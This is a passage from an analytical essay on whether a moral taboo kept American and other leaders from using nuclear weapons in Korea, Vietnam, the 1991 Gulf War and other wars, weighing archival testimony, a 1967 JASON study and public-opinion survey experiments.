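A sceptic can accept this history and still deny that a norm restrained anyone in Korea. Dulles thought that using atomic weapons would lose the United States its allies, not that the weapons were wrong, and a statesman who avoids an act because of its consequences is being prudent. Pauly reads even Nitze in roughly this way, as a hawk whose concern for material results and reputation helped to build a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo.

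Tannenwald replies that public opinion is not a material fact like the number of bombs in the stockpile. Even when a leader treats it as a political constraint, it can bring other people's moral values into the decision. If nobody had thought atomic weapons especially wrong, much of the constraint that Dulles complained of would have disappeared, even with the same bombs, targets and Soviet air force. She describes the norm as working "instrumentally" on Eisenhower and Dulles, who did not share it, and "substantively" on people such as Truman, who did.

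The reply refutes the claim that norms had no effect at all. A careless sentence about the atomic bomb brought a British prime minister on an emergency visit, while incendiary raids on North Korean towns did not. But not all of the opposition abroad was moral. Europeans who expected their countries to become the battleground were afraid of Soviet bombs, so deterrence was acting on Washington through its allies. Canadian officials who worried about wasting the ultimate weapon were making a strategic argument. The Indian warning was moral, but it concerned racism as well as the weapon. Only part of what Dulles called world opinion is therefore evidence for a nuclear norm, and the minutes do not show how large that part is.

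Smith's forecast also implies that the penalty for using atomic weapons would depend on the result, because he expected many allies to forgive their use if it won the war quickly. If, in the model above, the whole moral cost of 3 comes from others' disapproval, and a quick victory would end that disapproval, then a leader who puts the chance of such a victory at 0.7 faces an expected cost of 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. Victory would not reduce the moral cost for a leader who thinks the act wrong in itself. Concern about others' disapproval may therefore restrain leaders least when they are confident of a quick victory, and planners who propose a nuclear strike usually expect it to succeed.

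Korea is good evidence that by 1950 many people already saw the bomb as different from other weapons, and that American leaders paid attention to this. It is much weaker evidence that the norm kept those leaders from using it. Truman had several other reasons to refrain, any of which might have been enough. Eisenhower saw the taboo as an obstacle in March 1953, but in May he approved a plan that would have broken it.

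## Vietnam: accepting defeat without nuclear use

More than 58,000 American troops died in the Vietnam War, which the United States lost to an opponent without nuclear weapons. By mid-1967, American forces kept about 3,200 nuclear weapons on land in and around the Pacific. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, therefore calls the war one of the strongest tests of the taboo. But it is a strong test only if American leaders thought nuclear weapons would have helped, and they disagreed about that.

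### Planning for a war with China, 1964–65

Most of the early discussion concerned a Chinese invasion like the one in Korea. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that nuclear attacks were far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese army. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, saw no way to hold back such an army without tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Chiefs, was more doubtful. Rusk, by now Secretary of State, feared that nuclear use would bring in the Soviet Union. He had also been struck by how passionately Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader and an enemy of Beijing, opposed nuclear war in Asia. Chiang had a selfish reason too, since Taiwan was the most likely target of a Chinese counterattack.

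In November 1964 the Joint Chiefs asked for an advance decision to go, if necessary, to the full limits of military action, which plainly included nuclear weapons. At a meeting the next day McNamara said he could not imagine a case for considering them, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought there might be pressure to do so. Nobody settled the question, and the plan Johnson approved in December left out the Chiefs' wording. Eisenhower, whom Johnson consulted in February 1965, recommended threatening China with nuclear weapons and using them if its army intervened. He thought the "gentleman's agreement" of the Korean War should not bind anyone.

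George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, had written the fullest argument against nuclear use in October 1964. He expected the Soviet Union to respond if the United States used nuclear weapons on China, but he spent more than a dozen paragraphs on the political damage. He thought that using even one weapon would release the Soviet Union "from the inhibitions that world sentiment has imposed on it". This closely resembles Schelling's argument about precedent, which hardly appears in the Korean minutes. Ball's reasoning was prudential, but it assumed that world opinion was already restraining Moscow.

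McNamara's and Rusk's opposition to nuclear use was less absolute at the time than they later remembered. In May 1964 Rusk suggested announcing that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons to any attack on South Korea. In April 1965 McNamara told reporters, off the record, that inhibitions on nuclear use were "NOT overwhelming" and that the consequences might be worth accepting in some future situation. When the remarks reached the newspapers, he said there was no military requirement for the weapons. Tannenwald plausibly takes the briefing to have been a bluff, but people who regard an act as unmentionable do not usually bluff with it.

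### The JASON study

In the spring of 1966, a senior military officer with access to Johnson suggested at a party that the United States should occasionally "toss in a nuke" to keep the enemy guessing. Freeman Dyson (2003) recalls in *What is JASON?* that nobody could tell whether the officer was joking. Dyson, a physicist, belonged to JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon each summer. He and three colleagues decided to find out what would happen if someone took the idea seriously. *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, in the Los Angeles Times, also describes recurring talk in the Pentagon that year of using nuclear weapons to block the passes between North Vietnam and Laos.

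In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only nuclear strikes on military targets in the war zone that would spare civilians as far as practicable. They first asked what the United States could gain from such strikes if nobody responded with nuclear weapons.

| Target | What nuclear weapons could do | What limited the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Destroy large, concentrated formations | The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover |
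| Viet Cong bases in the South | Destroy even deep tunnels | Patrols had to find the tunnels to within a few hundred feet, and fallout might reach Saigon |
| Bridges | Destroy them more surely than ordinary bombs | A new guided conventional missile might do almost as well |
| Passes and trails | Block them with fallen trees | Work gangs could cut new paths, and a tree falls only once |

Airfields were ideal targets, and a few nuclear strikes would have closed the ten that still worked in North Vietnam. For other targets, the main difficulty was finding the enemy. In one American trial, observers in a slow plane spotted only 31 per cent of the targets laid out for them. The scientists guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day through fallen trees. At that rate, 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day, so even several hundred large nuclear weapons would close the trails for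 only weeks or months.

The scientists also calculated whether fallout could close a frontier. If Y megatons of fission products lie along a front of L miles, a man who walks across two weeks later receives about 800Y/L rem of radiation. They assumed that soldiers would tolerate 40 rem. Delivering that dose takes one megaton for every 20 miles, so a 100-mile front would need five megatons every fortnight, or 130 a year. This would barely deter a soldier from crossing once, but if the wind blew towards civilians 200 miles away half the time, they would receive about 400 rem over the year, which could kill them.

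Earlier war games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the armed forces, had made nuclear weapons look much more effective. In one game, 34 weapons killed 33,000 invaders, and in another, 208 weapons killed 140,000. Games at a second institute produced only about 100 casualties per strike. Dyson and colleagues trusted these more because the players had let the enemy adapt, whereas the RAND players had marched 310,000 men through mountain passes within a few days. The scientists thought that any of the games, if played for years, would end in stalemate.

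"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia", a 1967 JASON study, estimated that replacing the conventional bombing of North Vietnam's supply system would take 3,000 nuclear weapons a year. American aircraft had flown more than 28,000 attack sorties in the bombing campaign's first year, and a RAND study equated one nuclear weapon with about twelve sorties. That gives 2,400 weapons, which the JASON study raised to 3,000 because the year had included a 37-day pause. A nuclear campaign on that scale would have used up nearly the whole Pacific stockpile each year, yet porters and bicycles would still have carried supplies south.

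The risk of retaliation made nuclear use look much worse. American forces were packed into 14 bases containing about 70 target areas. A coordinated attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons would have essentially destroyed their ability to fight, and 150 would have been enough to cripple them even if half failed. China could not supply so many, but the Soviet Union could. Guerrillas might fire them from mortars, bring them close in small boats or drive them into a base in a captured truck. Three explosions, on the barracks at Pleiku, Da Nang and An Khe, might have killed 5,000 Americans, as many casualties as the war was then causing in a year. The scientists also feared that insurgents elsewhere would follow the example, for instance by attacking the Panama Canal.

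The retaliation scenario is the weaker half of the study. Tannenwald notes that the Soviet Union guarded its nuclear weapons too tightly to hand them readily to guerrillas. Dyson and colleagues also ignored the actual American war plans, which dealt with a Chinese invasion. They conceded that several hundred nuclear strikes could defeat a Chinese army that fought in large formations, though they expected it to move in small groups. But their finding that nuclear weapons would not win the existing war does not depend on retaliation.

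The scientists left out moral argument on purpose. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, explains in *What is JASON?* that raising ethical issues would have "cast doubt on the impartiality of our analysis", and that readers would have thought themselves just as capable of ethical judgment. So the scientists chose military language partly because they did not expect moral argument to persuade the Pentagon when it came from physicists, who had special authority on fallout and blast but not on ethics. Their readers may still have had moral scruples.

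Weinberg also admits that the study's conclusions were much as expected, and that without this expectation he would not have helped write it, for ethical reasons. This should lower confidence in the study a little, since scientists who expected the opposite answer would never have started it. His admission also makes every other document from the period harder to interpret, because a historian who had only the study's text would classify it as evidence for prudence and low military utility, although moral revulsion was one of the reasons it was written.

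Nobody has shown that the study changed a decision. McNamara later did not remember it and said he had not needed it, because he was already totally opposed to nuclear use. Seymour Deitchman, a defence analyst who had helped the authors, heard no more talk at the Pentagon that autumn about using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and thought McNamara might have stopped it.

### Khe Sanh, 1968

In January 1968 between 15,000 and 20,000 North Vietnamese troops surrounded 6,000 American Marines at Khe Sanh. Unusually, the enemy had massed in a known place, and almost no civilians lived nearby. On 31 January Robert Ginsburgh of the National Security Council staff asked General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether to study nuclear targets in case the position became desperate. Wheeler asked General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, Felt's successor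 in the Pacific. Sharp replied that they had already begun secret planning.

Westmoreland activated Fracture Jaw, a plan to move nuclear warheads into South Vietnam for use at short notice, according to Task & Purpose's *The Top American General In Vietnam Considered Using Nukes During The Siege*. War on the Rocks notes that senior officers made these preparations without presidential authorisation.

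Washington stopped the work within days, mainly for fear of a leak. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, proposed offering Westmoreland an extra reserve division so that the generals would never have to ask Johnson for nuclear weapons. He then apologised to Johnson for letting the subject arise. Wheeler still told Johnson that nuclear or chemical weapons would be "active candidates" if the situation changed dramatically. Rumours spread anyway, and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, said on American television that using nuclear weapons would be "sheer lunacy". Johnson was furious about the planning.

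American bombers dropped more than 100,000 tons of explosives on five square miles around the base, equal to ten of the ten-kiloton weapons in the JASON study. Johnson also approved a secret and very lethal new fragmentation shell. He evidently had no objection to killing the besiegers on an enormous scale. But because conventional bombing could do that, a nuclear strike would probably have added little. Westmoreland disagreed, and wrote in his memoirs that a few small nuclear weapons, or even the threat of them, might have ended the war quickly.

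### Nixon and Kissinger, 1969 and 1972

Richard Nixon wanted to strike a decisive blow in Vietnam and had no evident moral objection to using nuclear weapons. In February 1969 the Joint Chiefs' staff sent his administration five plans for escalation, the last of which included atomic, biological or chemical weapons. The planners warned of the reaction in Congress and abroad, especially in Japan. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought the plans were too risky in that political climate.

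Later that year Kissinger and a few aides developed Duck Hook, a plan for savage air attacks on North Vietnam. A separate, more secret study examined nuclear strikes on the railways from China. Kissinger told his staff that the administration's policy was not to use nuclear weapons, but he would not rule out using one nuclear device to block a railway pass if nothing else would work. His aide Roger Morris said he had seen nuclear targeting plans, but others remembered none.

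Nixon cancelled Duck Hook as large antiwar demonstrations approached. In his memoirs he blamed the public furor over escalation, but a member of Kissinger's staff recalled that the deciding reason was doubt about the operation's military effectiveness. Another aide, Lawrence Lynn, had argued in detail that the proposed blockade would fail. These reasons applied to the whole operation, so the cancellation is weak evidence about why Nixon did not use nuclear weapons in particular.

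On 25 April 1972 Nixon's recording system taped him discussing an attack on North Vietnam's dikes. When Kissinger estimated that it would drown 200,000 people, Nixon said he would rather use the nuclear bomb. Kissinger said that would be too much, and Nixon told him to "think big". A week later Nixon chose a naval blockade and heavier bombing, and rejected using nuclear weapons, bombing the dikes or invading the North. On 8 May he told the National Security Council that the United States was obviously not going to use nuclear weapons but should leave the threat hanging over the enemy.

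In 1985 Nixon told *Time* magazine that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, once to end the Vietnam War. He said he had rejected both nuclear weapons and an attack on the dikes because the targets were not military. The tapes make this explanation hard to believe. On 5 May 1972 he told Kissinger that he did not "give a damn" about civilian casualties, and Kissinger replied that he did care, because the world might see Nixon as a butcher. Nixon had also given a different reason in his 1978 memoirs, that the uproar would damage his foreign policy. Kissinger publicly denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in any concrete crisis, which is too strong given his own part in Duck Hook.

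Tannenwald concludes that the taboo constrained Nixon only because other people held it. The 1972 conversations and the memoirs support this conclusion. Polls had given Nixon reason for caution. Both before and after the Tet offensive, the communists' large attack of early 1968, Harris found about 25 per cent of Americans in favour of using atomic ground weapons and 55 per cent opposed. But Nixon had other reasons to refrain, including his wish for better relations with Moscow and Beijing.

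### Ruling out the bomb without a full analysis

Bundy recalled that fear of Russian or Chinese nuclear retaliation had mattered "very little, if at all". Fear of a wider war mattered more. In spring 1965 China signalled that it would stay out of the war if the Americans did not invade North Vietnam or bomb the North's dikes, and that nuclear weapons would not make it give up if war came. Tannenwald herself calls uncontrolled escalation the dominant concern of McNamara and others, which concedes a good deal to the deterrence explanation. She adds that nuclear use looked so escalatory partly because people already saw nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. That argument is reasonable for a single strike on an empty mountain pass, but a nuclear attack on China would have been a grave escalation whatever anyone thought of the weapons.

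Her claim that the bomb might have won the war is harder to accept. She reports that North Vietnam's leaders had expected a nuclear attack since August 1964, sent women and children to the countryside and planned for millions of casualties, but never considered surrender. She therefore doubts that nuclear weapons would have changed the outcome. This supports Mueller's explanation. Still, American decisions depended on what Americans believed, and Felt, Westmoreland and the Joint Chiefs believed the weapons would be useful, at least against massed troops.

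Civilian officials did strikingly little analysis of nuclear use. McNamara's Pentagon was famous for cost-benefit analysis, yet the only known systematic study of nuclear use in the war came from four outsiders who chose the subject themselves. In 1967 Ginsburgh listed creating a nuclear wasteland in southern North Vietnam as one of seven military options, but marked it "virtually unthinkable". In March 1968 a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson called atomic weapons unthinkable, apparently without discussion. Tannenwald infers that officials now had to justify even thinking about nuclear use.

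A sceptic would answer that people don't commission studies of ideas they think are bad. Dyson and colleagues wrote that experts and the public already agreed intuitively that the military gain would not justify the political damage. Even the physicist Edward Teller, a lifelong advocate of nuclear arms, called those who proposed using them in Vietnam idiots, because the weapons would not work against guerrillas. The haste over Khe Sanh also has an ordinary explanation, since a leaked nuclear study could embarrass a president whether or not he had moral objections. And the armed forces kept nuclear plans for a war with China, so the supposed ban on analysis applied mainly to civilians.

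Samuel Cohen's account is harder for a sceptic to explain. Cohen, a RAND weapons physicist who favoured nuclear use, described imaginary weapons to State Department planners in 1965. One was a giant cannon that would use small nuclear explosions to hurl conventional warheads hundreds of miles. The enemy would feel only conventional effects, and the nuclear explosions could even take place in the United States. The planners still objected unanimously. Cohen concluded that they cared only about whether anyone set off a nuclear explosive in war. This is one man's recollection, and he had a grievance, but he did not share the taboo and had no reason to exaggerate its influence.

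If his account is right, neither low military utility nor concern for civilians near the target explains the refusal. Schelling's view of the tradition could explain it, because a bright line against all nuclear explosions in war is easier to defend than a line with exceptions. Cohen's listeners may have thought the cannon was wrong, or only that it would set a dangerous precedent.

The best evidence that some officials thought nuclear use was wrong in itself concerns McNamara and Rusk. McNamara said he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 1997 he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision on Vietnam. He said the weapons were "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Rusk said his main objection was the killing of civilians, but he also cited fallout, political damage, a lack of good targets and adequate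 conventional alternatives. He made a possible exception for a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Most of this testimony is retrospective, but Daniel Ellsberg, then a Pentagon planner, recalled hearing McNamara argue passionately against first use in Europe in 1961, well before McNamara had a defeat in Vietnam to explain. Bundy thought that both men would have left office if Johnson had pressed them to decide on nuclear use in Vietnam, and that Johnson was privately glad of it.

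## The Gulf War of 1991 and the wars of other nuclear powers

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and on 17 January 1991 an American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces to drive them out. Iraq had chemical weapons and the world's fourth-largest conventional army, but no nuclear weapons. American planners feared heavy casualties, and American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons. Yet senior officials in Washington hardly discussed using them. Tannenwald therefore considers the Gulf War the clearest American case of a taboo that people had come to take for granted.

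The Gulf War battlefield suited small nuclear weapons better than Korea or Vietnam had. Low-yield weapons could have struck troops in the open desert, and they could have destroyed underground bunkers more easily than conventional bombs could. Some press reports suggested that in certain circumstances nuclear weapons would kill fewer people on both sides. The few people who publicly recommended using them gained a reputation as cranks.

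### Officials who took non-use for granted

In March 1992 a White House official told Tannenwald that, as far as the official knew, American nuclear use had never come up during the crisis. A civilian at the Pentagon told her that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gulf, had no nuclear options in its war plans. Military planners and several nuclear agencies did study nuclear retaliation for an Iraqi chemical or biological attack, but Tannenwald found no debate about it at the political level.

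John Sununu, the White House chief of staff and a well-known conservative, reportedly answered a question about tactical nuclear weapons with "we just don't do things like that". He didn't mention retaliation, targets or precedent, and people who have absorbed a norm tend to talk this way. But Tannenwald heard the remark second-hand, in an interview a year after the war. The remark is also nearly identical to a phrase she lists as a sign of a taboo, "we just don't do things like this". She may have based the list partly on what her interviewees told her, and if so, the match is weak evidence of a taboo.

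Other officials gave reasons for not using nuclear weapons. In January 1991 William Webster, the director of the CIA, said that breaking a forty-five-year-old taboo would seem so "appalling" that the United States should not consider it. A senior army planner worried about losing "the moral high ground", and nuclear threats might also have broken up the coalition. Dulles had similar worries about allied opinion, but he wanted to destroy the taboo that Webster was defending.

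One objection is that the United States could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this, but replies that decades of stigma had helped to produce such good conventional alternatives. Even if she is right, that does not make 1991 a better test of the taboo. Officials often remarked that the coalition could do equivalent damage with conventional arms, and officers compared the blast from fuel-air explosives to a small nuclear explosion. If they were right, a nuclear weapon offered almost no extra gain, and the slightest scruple or worry about precedent would have been enough to rule it out. So would plain caution, and Michael Cohen's *Nuclear weapons and the 1991 Gulf War* tests risk aversion as a rival explanation to the taboo. Tannenwald herself concedes that the war may be a poor test, because the coalition never got into serious trouble.

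The coalition's bombing of Iraq's cities wrecked the country's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians later died of disease and from lack of food, clean water and medical care. A small nuclear strike on troops in the desert might have killed fewer civilians, but it would have caused far more outrage. Many people evidently judged the type of weapon and not just the number of deaths.

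### Powell's answers to Cheney

In mid-October 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, asked Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about nuclear options. Powell recalls replying "Let's not even think about nukes" and saying they were not going to "let that genie loose". Cheney agreed but was curious what a strike would require. According to *My American Journey*, an extract from Powell's memoirs published in Time in 1995, the staff found that seriously damaging a single armoured division dispersed in the desert would take "a considerable number of small tactical nuclear weapons". The result unnerved Powell, who showed Cheney the analysis and then had it destroyed.

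Powell's account supports three explanations of non-use. His refusal even to think about using nuclear weapons fits the taboo. His remark about the genie fits the tradition of non-use, since a single breach might end that tradition for good. The staff's finding fits Mueller's view that nuclear weapons have little military utility. Powell apparently saw no conflict between these reasons and had no need to rank them, since they all led to the same answer. His memoirs do not settle which one mattered, because they leave unclear what he would have said if one small weapon could have destroyed the whole division.

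Powell refused before he saw the analysis, so its result cannot have caused the refusal. This is only weak evidence for a taboo, because he already disliked tactical nuclear weapons, a dislike that Cheney thought might come from his army service in Europe, and he may have considered them useless long before the staff did any calculations. He also produced the analysis when Cheney insisted, which a person bound by a taboo in Hutton Webster's strict sense would not have done.

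Cheney remembered more resistance. In a 2000 interview quoted by The Cipher Brief, he said he had to ask "a number of times" before the Joint Staff did any planning. The staff then told him it would take 17 weapons to destroy one division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, "Or at least that is what I was told". That number may well have been sound, because armour spread across a desert is a much harder target than the troops in a 1951 study, which expected one bomb to destroy a Chinese army of three divisions but assumed they were crowded together in a known place. But the staff who produced the number had not wanted to do the work, and Tannenwald had noticed that officers who opposed using the bomb in Korea rarely found good targets for it. Historians cannot check the analysis's assumptions because Powell had it destroyed.

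Powell also wanted to eliminate the army's nuclear weapons altogether and was pressing Cheney to do so. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush agreed to give up most American tactical nuclear weapons, a decision that Powell recalled took him ten minutes. In 2011 Powell gave another reason for restraint, saying that using nuclear weapons in general would be "suicidal". That is an argument from deterrence, and it hardly applies to Iraq in 1991.

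### The warning about chemical weapons

At Camp David in December 1990, Bush decided that the United States would not use nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. His administration nevertheless encouraged Iraq to fear a nuclear response, a policy that James Baker, the Secretary of State, called "calculated ambiguity". In January 1991 Baker met the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz in Geneva. By his own account, Baker said that if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction on American forces, the American people would demand revenge, "and we have the means to exact it", but he did not specify the means.

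Tannenwald says that American leaders knew they were bluffing. That seems true of Bush but is less clearly true of Cheney, who said in 2000 that he had wanted to know whether nuclear weapons were an option "if something happened". He did not recall discussing it with Bush. Cheney repeatedly asked how many nuclear weapons it would take to destroy a division, so he did not regard their use as unthinkable. The claim that officials hardly discussed nuclear use is therefore more accurate for the White House than for Cheney's office.

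A vague nuclear threat works only if the enemy doubts the taboo. Baker's warning would have had little effect if Saddam Hussein had been sure that the taboo would stop the Americans from using nuclear weapons, but he seems to have expected a nuclear attack. In *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, the journalist Paul Iddon quotes a tape made a month before the invasion of Kuwait, in which Saddam tells his advisers that if things get difficult, "the Americans or the British will use the atomic weapons against me", and that Israel will too.

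Baker believed that his threat had worked, because Saddam implied it to interrogators after his capture. This is weak evidence, since Baker was repeating other people's account of what a prisoner had hinted years after the war. The tape also shows that Saddam feared a nuclear attack months before the Geneva meeting, so Baker did not create that fear, though it may have made Saddam hold back his chemical weapons.

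American officials used the same ambiguity again later in the 1990s. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that they denied having any plans to use nuclear weapons against Iraq but declined to rule out "any capability available to us". Governments that rely on such threats have a reason to hide how strongly they feel bound by a norm, so their public statements may make the norm look weaker than it is. Politicians who want to appear moral, by contrast, exaggerate its strength.

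### Polls and the contingent taboo

In January 1991, 24 per cent of Americans told pollsters they would support using nuclear weapons if conventional forces could not defeat Iraq quickly. Support was 45 per cent when the question said that nuclear weapons might save the lives of American troops. The two questions differed in more than one way, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the prospect of saving troops raised support. Later survey experiments avoided this problem by changing one detail at a time.

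These polls also make it hard to say whether the taboo had grown stronger, because the answer depends on which question one uses. The lower figure is almost the same as the 25 per cent of Americans that Harris found in favour of using atomic ground weapons in the 1960s, during the Vietnam War. The higher one equals the 45 per cent who told Gallup in November 1950 that they favoured dropping the bomb in a war with China.

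Lynn Eden's *The Contingent Taboo* (2010), a contribution to a symposium on Tannenwald's book, treats the taboo as contingent, meaning it holds in some circumstances but not in others. The 1991 polls fit this description. In the model above, the state had a fixed moral cost of 3 and a limit of 12, so it would forgo a gain of 11. If people feel much less guilt about a strike that saves their own soldiers, and the moral cost falls to 1, the limit drops to 10 and the state takes the gain. Such a norm is weakest in these wars, where leaders are also most tempted to break it.

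This affects how we interpret what officials said in 1991, when they expected to win a conventional war. Nobody knows what Sununu would have said if a chemical attack had killed thousands of American soldiers.

### Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union

Tannenwald acknowledges that the United States may be an easy case for her argument, because it is an open democracy whose leaders are exposed to public opinion and like to think of their country as humane. She suggests that a state such as Israel may observe the taboo mainly as a concession to others who believe in it. There is much less evidence from other countries, and most of it concerns what their enemies expected.

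In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had never declared that it had nuclear weapons. According to one account that Paul cites, Israel had 20 to 25 of them and missiles that could reach all the major Arab capitals. Israel's leaders reportedly put their nuclear forces on alert during the war, but Paul says little about their discussions. He concentrates on the Egyptians, who knew about the Israeli programme and took it seriously. Some prominent Egyptians wanted Soviet nuclear weapons in Egypt, or at least a Soviet guarantee, but Moscow refused. President Anwar Sadat and his advisers planned to fight for about three weeks and only within 20 miles of the Suez Canal. They reasoned that Israel would not use nuclear weapons to keep the Sinai, which it had occupied since 1967, unless Egypt also threatened Tel Aviv or the Israeli heartland.

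Paul interprets this as reliance on a taboo against using nuclear weapons for anything less than a state's survival. Deterrence explains the plan at least as well, because the Egyptians limited their attack to avoid provoking a nuclear response. General Saad el-Shazly, the Egyptian chief of staff, also gave a simpler reason, that a limited attack was all "our capabilities would permit". One contributor to a roundtable on *Tempting Fate*, by the political scientist Paul Avey, credits Avey with showing how conventional military weakness may help a non-nuclear state in a dispute with a nuclear one. If that is because a weak attacker cannot threaten anything worth a nuclear strike, Egypt did not need a taboo to protect it from one.

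Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Britain sent a naval force that retook them, and some of its ships apparently carried nuclear depth charges and bombs. According to unconfirmed press reports, a submarine with Polaris nuclear missiles also headed south after the Argentines sank the destroyer HMS *Sheffield*. The political scientist George Quester thought the ships carried nuclear weapons because the navy was following its standard procedures and had no time to unload them. Their presence need not mean that anyone in London planned to use them.

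Paul again relies on the attacker's reasoning. Argentina's military rulers considered a possible British nuclear strike and dismissed it, because breaking the taboo would outrage the world and both superpowers would step in to prevent it. The first reason refers to a norm, but one that worked through other countries' anger. However, Argentina's diplomats had advised that Britain would probably cut off relations and impose sanctions without fighting at all. If the junta believed them, it had little reason to think about nuclear weapons before the invasion. The Falklands were also of little economic or strategic value to Britain, and Argentina did not threaten Britain itself. Britain never faced Paul's hardest case, in which it had suffered major losses and still could not dislodge the Argentines.

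The Soviet Union fought guerrillas in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and withdrew without defeating them. Paul treats the war only briefly, as a sign that the taboo had taken hold in both superpowers, and he cites no Soviet discussion of nuclear use. He admits that Soviet leaders may have worried about the nuclear balance with the United States and about losing the allegiance of smaller states. Another reason for non-use is that guerrillas in mountains make poor nuclear targets, as Dyson and colleagues had found for Vietnam. In 1982, Moscow publicly promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise could reflect a norm, but Moscow gave up little by making it during a war in which the weapons had few targets.

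The Soviet war in Afghanistan would be the most useful of these cases if historians had better records of it. Soviet leaders did not face free elections or a free press, so public opinion at home constrained them less than it did Nixon. Evidence that they privately thought using nuclear weapons was wrong would strongly support the existence of a taboo, but their restraint alone does not, because each of the other explanations also predicts it.

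Another weakness in Paul's method is that he infers from attacks on nuclear states that the attackers trusted the taboo. He takes Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991, for example, as a sign that Iraq's leaders felt fairly confident Israel would not respond with nuclear weapons. Saddam's taped prediction suggests otherwise. Leaders sometimes attack a nuclear state even though they think it might use its weapons, so an attack alone is weak evidence that they believe in a taboo.

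### Inferring motives from what officials said

Nearly all the testimony about 1991 comes from people who knew how the war had ended and had a reputation to protect. In his memoirs, Powell presents himself as a soldier unnerved by nuclear weapons. Cheney, in an interview, presents himself as a defence secretary who had to press reluctant officers for an answer, and Baker presents himself as a diplomat whose warning protected American troops. Cheney and Powell agree that Cheney asked for the analysis and that the number of weapons was large. Their agreement makes those facts more credible because they felt differently about tactical nuclear weapons, but it does not show why either of them thought a strike would be a mistake.

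Paul's interviews raise similar doubts. He questioned Egyptian and Argentine participants in 1990, seventeen years after the 1973 war and eight years after the Falklands War. People who helped plan an attack on a nuclear power have good reason to say they thought carefully about its nuclear weapons, because otherwise they would be admitting that they gambled with their country's survival.

Officials also choose reasons that suit their listeners, so historians cannot infer their motives from their words alone. The JASON scientists, for example, left ethics out of their Vietnam study. In 1990, an officer who found nuclear weapons repugnant could have given a practical reason against using them, such as the number needed to destroy a division, while an officer who merely thought them useless could have talked to a journalist about the moral high ground.

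Bush's decision at Camp David is more informative than most of the remarks, because he made it in private and it contradicted the impression his government wanted to give. It shows that he intended not to use nuclear weapons even after a chemical attack, when many Americans would have demanded revenge. But he could have changed his mind if the attack had come, and the decision alone does not show whether he thought a nuclear reply would be wrong, dangerous or unnecessary.

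## The Syrian bomb-laboratory experiment and its successors

In Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, officials had several reasons for not using nuclear weapons, and nobody can rerun a war with one of those reasons removed. A survey experiment comes closer to isolating a single reason, because researchers randomly assign each respondent one of several versions of a scenario. Any difference between the groups' answers then comes from either the change in the text or chance.

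In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino reported the experiment that most later ones copy or challenge. In January 2011 they asked Americans to imagine that Al Qaeda was building nuclear bombs at a site in Syria, which the United States could attack with either nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, and both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. Only the conventional strike's chance of success varied, across three groups of about 150 people each. The researchers asked which strike people preferred and, separately, whether they would approve if the government chose the nuclear one.

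| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Chance that the nuclear strike succeeds | Preferred the nuclear strike | Would approve of the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 48% |
| 70% | 90% | 51% | 56% |
| 45% | 90% | 69% | 77% |

The middle approval figure comes from a press account, Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. In a second experiment, respondents read that the United States had already carried out the nuclear strike, and more than two-thirds approved.

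### What the aversion was worth

When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to destroy the site, 81 per cent of respondents preferred the conventional one. About half would have chosen each if respondents had cared only about destroying the site, so the result shows an aversion to using nuclear weapons. A moderate advantage overcame that aversion in many people: when the nuclear strike was 20 percentage points more likely to succeed, 51 per cent preferred it. The median respondent would therefore accept about a 20-point lower chance of success to avoid using a nuclear weapon.

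Assuming that nobody becomes less willing to use the weapon as its advantage grows, the three groups together show how widely people differed in the advantage they needed. About 19 per cent needed none, another 32 per cent needed up to 20 percentage points, and 18 per cent needed between 20 and 45. The remaining 31 per cent still refused when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work.

If Americans had ruled out first use whatever its advantage, the share preferring it would have stayed near 19 per cent in every group. At most, the last 31 per cent ruled it out in this way, and some of them might have changed their minds if the advantage had been 60 or 80 points. Press and colleagues conclude that the public's aversion is weak and has few features of a taboo. The second claim is safer than the first, because accepting a 20-point greater risk that terrorists keep their bomb factory to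 avoid using a nuclear weapon suggests a fairly strong aversion.

With groups of only 150 people, the true figure behind the 51 per cent could easily be anywhere from 43 to 59. Interpolating between the groups with that range suggests that the middle respondent would switch to the nuclear strike once its advantage in the chance of success reached somewhere between 15 and 27 points. But chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from 19 to 51 to 69 per cent.

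### Why people objected

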